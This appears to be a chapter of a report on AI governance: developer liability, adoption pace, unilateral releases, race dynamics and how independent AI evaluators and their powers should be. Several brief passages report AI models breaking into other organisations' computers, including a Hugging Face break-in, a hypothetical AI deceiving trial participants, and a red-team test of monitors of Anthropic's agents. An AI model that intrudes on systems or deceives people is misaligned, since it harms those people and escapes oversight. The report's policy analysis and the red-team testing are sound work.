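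Ignoring benefits to others can even make a company too cautious. If a project has a 40% chance of failing and a failure would hurt only the company, the company expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 and drops it, though society's expected gain is 7. Gans (2024) points out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that economists who study innovation usually worry that it happens too slowly.

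### Making developers pay

The textbook remedy for an external cost is to charge it to whoever causes it. If the law made the developer pay the full 980 after a failure, the developer would expect −10.2, as society does in the first case, and would give up the release without a referee. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that this threat should be the main way to govern AI.

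Weil favours strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares this to the law on pet tigers, whose owners must pay for a neighbour's injuries however careful they were. Courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that few judges understand. Developers would also have a reason to look for new precautions, whereas a regulator can mostly enforce only those already known.

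Full liability would stop the release even when other people stand to gain 15 from it. Weil proposes rewarding developers for those benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a payment of 15 on success would raise the developer's expected payoff from −10.2 to 4.5, which again matches society's.

The bigger problem is that a company can't pay more than it has. If losing 200 would bankrupt the developer, its expected gain is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8, so it releases the model anyway. Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

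Weil's solution is to charge developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which the court divides among the victims, awarding each another $20 million. Weil expects a jury to judge the risk better than a regulator could have beforehand, because the jury has seen how the system failed.

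American courts would resist this. They normally require malice or recklessness before they punish a defendant, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the harm. In this example, the award is 200 times the harm. Weil acknowledges that the method also fails if a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first. If only one in ten such releases led to a lawsuit, and the award stayed the same, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk.

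Weil would therefore also require developers to buy insurance, and to buy more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer, or raise enough money to cover itself, couldn't release the model.

Supporters of liability disagree about whether to cap it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends that developers alone bear strict but limited liability for certain catastrophic accidents. Weil rejects the best-known precedent for a cap, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what American nuclear companies could owe and made them insure up to the limit. He thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but weakens the incentive to prevent disasters larger than the limit. His objection is strongest for the disasters that AI developers fear most. But even unlimited liability can't deter a company from risking a disaster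 that it expects would leave nobody to sue it, so someone must have the power to refuse permission beforehand.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Developers can release a model or drop it, but society can also adopt a technology slowly and watch for trouble. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster.

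In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming is 20%. They doubled a survey's estimate of existential risk to get this figure, to allow for lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it arrives, half of the industries that have switched can't switch back, and the damage in each is between one and five times the value of what it produces.

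Each year without a disaster is mildly reassuring. The 20% probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Industries should therefore switch gradually, starting with the least dangerous. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because, in the model, a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less.

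Companies that bear only part of the damage switch to AI too early. Industries may also switch in the wrong order, since AI may be very profitable in an industry where it does great public harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each industry for the expected damage it ignores. If the government can't tailor the tax, they suggest keeping AI out of the industries where it is most dangerous until the risk looks low enough.

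They assume that the danger becomes clear over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans replies that people may discover some harms only through use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it also does harm worth 4 in each. The first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so a cautious planner would wait. But if only use reveals whether the technology is harmful, the planner learns nothing by waiting. After a one-period trial, the planner can stop if it is harmful and continue if it is safe. Counting the second period at 90% of its value, the chance to continue is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, so the trial is worth −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43 overall.

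This depends on the planner being able to stop. If the planner had to continue whatever happened, the same trial would be worth −0.38. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, learning through use should make an optimistic planner adopt more slowly, although it can still justify a small trial by a pessimistic planner.

Which model fits AI depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as with students who use AI for their assignments. A referee that held back a homework assistant until it was sure of the effects on students might never approve it. In a separate model of two competing lines of research, Gans similarly finds that liability after the fact often works better than restrictions in advance. That is a good reason to let people try things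 whose harm they can undo and pay for. But nobody had to release the AI models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 to discover that they could do it, and after an extinction there would be no chance to improve the next release.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Even unselfish people can take too much risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. If any one of them can act alone, the group will act too often.

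Suppose five developers could each release a model with the same new capability, and a release by any of them would have the same effect on the world. The true value of a release is −1, so nobody should release the model. Each developer estimates this value independently and without bias, with a standard deviation of 1. To think the release is good, a developer must overestimate its value by more than one standard deviation, which has a probability of 16%. The chance that all five get it right is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 58%. With ten developers, it would be 82%.

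Even if developers' estimates are correct on average, the outcome depends on the most optimistic one. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released about a dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they "could do little harm". Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits became one of the country's worst pests.

One solution is to have the developers decide together, but how well this works depends heavily on the voting rule. The table compares the harmful release with a beneficial one worth +1. The referee in the table is no better at estimating than the developers.

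| Who decides | Chance that the harmful release happens | Chance that the beneficial release happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 58% | 99.99% |
| One developer, chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| Any one developer, if a referee agrees | 9% | 84% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| The average of the five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five, so that each has a veto | 0.01% | 42% |

A referee can therefore help without having better judgement than the developers, as long as it makes different mistakes. But a majority vote does better on both counts. A veto works best when the group holds it jointly. If each developer has its own, the curse works in reverse, and the most pessimistic developer blocks more than half of the beneficial releases.

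These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, where they always erred together, the chance of a harmful release by any of them would fall from 58% to 16%, but a vote would no longer help, and neither would a referee who used the same test. When developers instead share separate evidence and combine their estimates, their errors partly cancel out, which is why the average in the table does so well. In practice, people often still disagree after seeing the same evidence, and some evidence is dangerous to share.

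Developers could also correct for the curse on their own. A developer that wants to release a model when its rivals don't should wonder whether it has made the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if there are four developers, and good and bad proposals are equally common, each should act only when its estimate is above 1 rather than above 0. This would cut the chance of the harmful release from about 50% to 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues on similar grounds against assuming that the curse affects everyone. But developers can only make this correction if they know roughly how many others could act and believe that they themselves may be wrong.

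The strongest objection is that acting against the majority has sometimes turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Many scientific advances also began with someone who ignored the majority, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends this kind of independence. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may have offset too much deference to authority in the past. That wouldn't be a reason to welcome the curse in an industry that already rewards boldness.

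Someone also has to decide who votes. A poll of AI developers would leave out the public and everyone who never started a company because they thought building such models was a mistake. And if each country decides for itself, the decision falls to the most optimistic country instead of the most optimistic developer.

### Racing against a rival

Developers in a race can see a danger clearly and still find that caution isn't in their interest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team's safety is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

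A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers losing to a successful rival as bad as a disaster. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

First, suppose that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both take every precaution, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowered its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning would rise by half a percentage point, but it would also have a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it won. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

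Next, suppose each team knows its own capability. A weak team now knows it will probably lose unless it takes risks. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice, each sets its safety at half its capability. The more capable team still wins, and its safety averages two thirds, so the risk of disaster is 33%.

Finally, suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could drop to just under 0.2 and win. That team would rather build an AI with a 20% chance of working than lose. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, where its rival could overtake it only by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

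The authors' formulas also show what happens with less enmity or more teams:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing about rivals can lower the risk rather than raise it if capability matters much less than risk-taking and the teams are on fairly good terms. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 72% when each team knows only its own capability and 35% when each also knows the other's. In a later model, from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, this knowledge also has two opposing effects, since countries that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

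On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped people fix the flaws, but rivals also learned from it what Anthropic could do. A referee that publishes its findings could create the same problem. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger or keep quiet, and a rival that then decides whether to speed up. Laboratories that are further ahead have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. The rival knows this and treats a voluntary warning as only modest evidence of progress.

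A warning compelled by a referee would not be discounted in this way. In Ding's model, in any case where a voluntary warning sometimes makes a rival speed up, a compulsory one always would. But compulsory warnings would also alert defenders to dangers that laboratories would otherwise have hidden, so they could still reduce accidents overall. Ding finds that sending some of the reports through a confidential channel can reduce the racing that each public warning sets off. Rivals do respond to news of this kind. Ding notes that OpenAI began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

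There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more, but added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Contrary to predictions registered in advance, players were no more careful when the risk could reach 90% than when it could reach 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

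In a reanalysis of the data, players were more likely to make an unsafe move just after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people treat a danger to everyone.

Other models suggest that developers can race even when the prize is bad. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In a large enough market, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) finds that developers can be reckless even if they all fear the damage much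 more than they value winning.

A race to the bottom is not inevitable, however. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may instead wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments. *To regulate or not* (2019) identifies long races in which society would do better with more risk-taking than with strict safety rules.

Where a race is dangerous, the remedy has to change what rivals expect of each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams or merging them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest giving firms ways to commit themselves to caution and setting up a careful public competitor. Liability helps less here, because if one company's progress frightens another into releasing a dangerous model, the victims can sue the second company but, as Weil concedes, can hardly sue the first. He suggests exempting developers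 from some competition law so that they can agree to slow down.

A referee could enforce such an agreement if it had authority over every serious competitor. That may be hard to arrange. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

In the model, even a referee with authority over only one team could reduce the danger. The leader who was ahead by 0.3 faced a 70% risk of disaster. If a national referee made that leader take every precaution, its foreign rival could win with a safety of just under 0.7, and the risk would fall to about 30%. But the winner would then be the team that no referee oversees, so the leader would have a strong reason to oppose the rule.

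## What makes a referee independent

A company that expects a strict referee to cost it the lead has a reason to look for a lenient one. Independence is supposed to prevent this, but contracts rarely mention a reward or punishment for a particular verdict, so outsiders need something easier to check. Five questions cover most of the ways a developer could influence a verdict:

1. Who chooses the referee?
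2. Who pays it?
3. Who can end its access to the developer's models and staff?
4. Who controls what it publishes?
5. Where do its staff come from, and where do they go next?

Access can matter as much as money to a referee's independence, though people usually ask about money. An evaluator that funds itself still can't test a model if the developer won't give it access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and funding. They also require that the evaluators can repeat their tests and keep working over time. This matters because an evaluator that is free to publish anything this year may still soften its report to get access again next year.

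### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence that such arrangements change verdicts comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, less than it usually cost to take the measurements.

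Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. Their experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private audit firms. In each region, a random half of the plants moved to a new system with four parts:

- The plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor.
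- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that there was a 20% chance of a check, but the visits were unannounced.
- From the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings turned out to be in these checks.

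Towards the end, the researchers sent the same agencies to a sample of the plants that had stayed under the old system. They found that 29% of audits at these plants falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, perhaps because a suspiciously clean plant would have attracted attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

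Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. If pollution followed a bell curve, that cut would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

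Every plant in the new system got all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that linking pay to accuracy helped. The old system already had certification, rotation and a threat of lost business, but auditors still misreported, so those measures weren't enough. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

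The most useful finding for AI is that the same auditors became more honest when their terms of work changed, so hiring people of good character would solve only part of the problem. The repeat visits would be harder to copy. A second team could rerun a test on the same version of an AI model and catch a result the first team had invented, but nobody can measure whether an evaluator was right to call a risk acceptable. Random assignment is also harder because there are only a handful of developers and few people able to judge them. An AI evaluator may be completely honest and still miss the danger, whereas Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but had reasons not to.

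Finance had the same conflict of interest, with worse results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities the banks sold. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages, and those securities then collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison between an agency that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

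### Five candidates for the job

The table gives typical answers to the five questions for five kinds of body that people have suggested as judges of AI. The details vary between agreements.

| Body | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can end its access | Who controls publication | Where its staff come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluator, such as METR | The developer | Donors | The developer | The evaluator, apart from redactions | Research groups and developers |
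| Paid audit firm | The developer | The developer | The developer | Whoever the contract says | Consulting and technology firms |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The developer, unless a law compels access | The government | Much the same pool as the nonprofits |
| Board committee | The company | The company | The company | The company | The company's own directors |
| Rival company | The two companies | The rival | Either company | Whatever the two agree | The rival's employees |

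METR has good answers on money and publication. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October 2026, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. METR has also been willing to embarrass Anthropic, publishing its finding in November that the company had understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

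But Anthropic chose METR, and its promise of ongoing access is voluntary. A developer may also choose when to invite an evaluator. METR's first assessment inside Anthropic, in March 2026, was a one-off. One employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several weaknesses that nobody had known about. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers may be keener on one-off reviews when they expect good news.

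One paid evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead a team that tests Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for this, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's size does give it one advantage, because it has enough clients to survive losing any one of them, whereas a small evaluator might have to close.

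That advantage shrinks if the firm has invested heavily in the relationship. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and with that much invested, Accenture will want Anthropic to stay. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so a damning report on a popular model could hurt that business. Anthropic's own criteria say that an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets them depends on how much the new business matters to it.

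A government institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it may need their goodwill to see models before release. It also answers to politicians, who may want their own country's companies to win. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had this problem half a century ago. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made American agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence.

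Institutes can also depend on one another. Adan and colleagues studied three exercises in which an international network of government institutes tested AI together. In one, held in 2025, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. A government in Kenya's position may be free of the developers' influence but still have to rely on another government's results.

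Board committees do worst on the five questions because the company controls nearly everything about them. Charnock and colleagues give these internal checks the more suitable job of hearing evaluators' serious concerns when managers haven't dealt with them. A company can, however, give up some control over a body it funds. Meta's Oversight Board hears users' appeals against the company's decisions about their posts. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must consent before anyone ends one. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

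Curi reports that Elon Musk's idea of review by rivals included American and Chinese companies checking each other's models. A rival has the expertise and doesn't need a fee. But it gains if a competitor's release is late, so it has a reason to raise false alarms. Two rivals that regularly judge each other could also settle into a tacit agreement to go easy on each other. Either way, each would learn how far ahead the other was, which can make a race more dangerous.

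### What evaluators ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluators that one of them, the nonprofit Transluce, founded and chairs. Its open letter on embedded evaluators, published in September 2026, has since gathered more than 200 signatories, according to Transluce's *Governance*. They include Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several organisations that evaluate AI. The AI Evaluator Forum sets five minimum conditions:

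- Developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose possible conflicts of interest.
- Each developer should admit several evaluating organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and should be able to speak directly to the developer's board. The developer has a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
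- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by other means, and evaluators should have funding that they can trust to continue.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do similar risk assessments.

These conditions cover publication thoroughly, but money less so. They allow a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. But even with a flat fee, an evaluator's future income depends on its findings if the developer rehires only evaluators whose last report it liked. The secure funding that the letter demands would help, but the letter doesn't specify where the money should come from or who should choose the evaluators.

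The permitted redactions could also become a loophole, because much of what happens inside an AI company counts as intellectual property. Anthropic lists information about computing power and training among the things it can't share publicly, and evidence of danger will often be found in that kind of information. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Readers would then know that something important was missing, but they still couldn't judge it for themselves.

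The letter cites the forum's earlier and more detailed standard, AEF-1, which dates from December 2025 and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. As Adan and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 covers whether the evaluators had enough access, computing power and time, and whether they controlled the scope, methods and presentation of their work. At a minimum, they must be able to send the model open-ended queries. The standard also bars the company under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Anyone who owns shares directly in that company, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the evaluation. METR and a few others had begun to use AEF-1 by the time of the letter.

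### Gaps in the standard

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about the AI industry's influence on those who study it, thinks the AEF-1 standard has many gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) illustrates them with a story about a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts of interest.

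The checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, not jobs they have just left or hope to get. Bak-Coleman found examples of both. When METR assessed Anthropic ahead of its stock market flotation, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report evaluating OpenAI. Scientific journals are often stricter. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

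AEF-1 also does not expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still has a stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under the standard but could continue the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a rule for similar cases when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

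Bak-Coleman adds that the standard can't stop developers from using future access to pressure evaluators, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The access problem is more serious because it affects every evaluator that hopes to return, including those with no financial ties.

Some of his other examples are less damning than they sound. AEF-1 also includes a general instruction to disclose any relevant conflict, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own page of disclosures. METR therefore revealed something the checklist didn't specifically cover. But people easily forget or excuse their own conflicts, which is why checklists are useful, and a question about the past four years would take almost no effort to add. Even with disclosure, a reader who learns that an evaluator was discussing a job with the company has a reason to trust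 the report less but can't tell how much less.

### Shared money, friends and beliefs

A developer can also influence its evaluators without meaning to, if they all belong to the same small community. An earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced links between AI companies, charities and the forum's 12 member organisations. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, many of which belong to the effective altruism movement. The charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for an effective altruist funder before co-founding Guidelight, one of the groups in the network.

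Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the top AI companies. OpenAI's models carried out a break-in at Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators of it is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

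METR replies that it takes no funding from the leading developers. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to evaluating what its models can do. Both replies are reasonable, but they don't fully answer the complaint. METR's funding policy rules out direct funding from those developers, but not ties through marriage, friendship or job offers. The small number of experts explains why these ties exist, but readers of the report still have to decide whether the ties affected it.

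Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and their investors' charities paid for the environmental inspectors. Under METR's own policy, the test is similar: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. The oil comparison is imperfect, though, because many effective altruists fund evaluators because they fear AI. A donor who fears the technology and profits from it could make an evaluator harsher or more lenient, or have no effect.

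Shared beliefs may do more harm than financial ties, because they can affect a verdict even when everyone is honest. Kalkar and colleagues describe a concern that evaluators and developers move in the same social circles, think about risk in similar ways and could form a "monoculture". A referee can't catch the developers' mistakes if it makes the same ones.

Kalkar and her colleagues think this is already happening in the choice of which dangers to check. Most American proposals for independent verification organisations focus on catastrophes and on the few companies that build the most capable models. They contain little about employers that use AI to screen job applicants or schools that use it as a tutor. Kalkar and one of her co-authors work at Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI, so a wider remit for these organisations could bring it more customers. Even so, the argument fits the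 earlier evidence that developers may neglect ordinary harms.

An outside evaluator who has never worked with advanced AI is less likely to share the developers' assumptions but more likely to miss a technical fault. The letter's demand for several evaluators with different viewpoints is a sensible compromise, provided that their viewpoints really differ. Three organisations with the same donors and former colleagues would satisfy the wording but add little.

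### Loosening the developer's hold

The proposed remedies mostly copy arrangements from other industries. Each improves the answer to one or two of the five questions and leaves the rest unchanged.

*Pooled fees* would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any one developer's approval. The proposals differ mainly in whether developers would have to contribute. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests starting a fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety association. The Federation of American Scientists prefers a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from companies that opt in. Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory, as they are for the drug companies whose fees have helped pay for government reviews of new medicines since 1992.

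A voluntary funding pool weakens the developers' influence but doesn't remove it. If five companies each provided a fifth of the money, any of them could threaten to withdraw its share after a bad report. The most careless company might never join. Compulsory fees avoid both problems, but they require a law, and someone has to set the budget. Companies that could no longer bargain with their evaluator would then have a reason to lobby for a small budget. A pool also doesn't guarantee access if each company still decides whom to let in.

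*Assigned auditors* proposes taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Kalkar and her colleagues want evaluators to bid for each job by submitting a plan, and an independent committee to pick the winner on competence before considering price. The developer could object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't reject an evaluator to get a more lenient one. Evaluators would be paid for completing the work, with no bonus for a clean result or for a long list of faults, because rewarding faults would encourage false alarms.

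Assigning auditors to developers works best when there are many auditors, and AI has few. Suppose only three organisations were qualified to assess a leading developer, and it had a review every six months. Even if they took strict turns, each would know it would be back within 18 months. A developer may also be slower to share its secrets with an evaluator it didn't choose, so assignment could make the referee more independent but less well informed.

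*Cooling-off periods* make people wait before they take a job with a company they have judged. Bank supervisors and financial auditors in the United States have such rules, and so do nuclear inspectors. Charnock and colleagues think such rules would give embedded evaluators less reason to please a future employer. Rotating evaluators would deal with a related problem, that people who share an office for years become friends. But a waiting period makes evaluation a less attractive career when there are already too few evaluators, and rotation sends people away just as they have come to understand a developer's systems. An alternative with smaller drawbacks is to have colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the embedded team's findings.

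Past jobs are harder to deal with than future ones. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so in December 2026 a ban on evaluators who had worked for a developer in the past 48 months would exclude nearly everyone who had helped to build a chatbot since then. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be neither practical nor desirable. They put more weight on disclosing conflicts and managing them in proportion to their severity.

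*An overseer of auditors* would decide who may evaluate AI, inspect their work and dismiss those who do it badly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She heads a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would probably benefit from rules that kept out unaccredited firms. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the accountants who audit American companies. Companies fund it through compulsory fees, and a government agency oversees its budget.

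That reform still let companies choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the agency that regulates American stock markets testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

An overseer for AI would need experts too, and would have to recruit them from the same small field. Politicians could pressure it if it belonged to the government, and the industry might if it didn't. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it never carry out evaluations itself, so that it has no work of its own to defend.

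The checks in Gujarat suggest how an overseer might manage with limited staff. A 20% chance that a technical agency would visit unannounced and repeat the measurements, along with the other changes, was enough to make most auditors truthful. An AI overseer could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests and publish any differences. But its team would need access to the developer's offices to do this, and the developer can refuse as long as access is voluntary.

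## What powers a referee should have

For now, an American AI developer can release a model despite a damning report. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator could punish the factories that polluted most. An AI referee could have similar powers or much greater ones.

| Power | What happens to the developer after a bad finding | How the power can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the finding | Customers, investors and journalists may react | Few people read it, or redactions hide the important part |
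| Report it to the board or the government | Someone with authority over the company knows about it | That person does nothing |
| Refuse a certificate | It loses whatever depends on having one, such as insurance | Nobody asks for a certificate |
| Delay a release | It has to wait, usually while it fixes the fault | The model does its damage inside the company |
| Stop training | It has to stop building the model | A rival elsewhere carries on |

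The table lists the powers from weakest to strongest, but the order can differ in practice. A critical report could cost a company billions if it comes out in the week the company sells shares, while a private report to an official who files it away costs the company nothing. A certificate can be little more than a marketing aid, but it amounts to a veto if the law forbids anyone to release a model without one.

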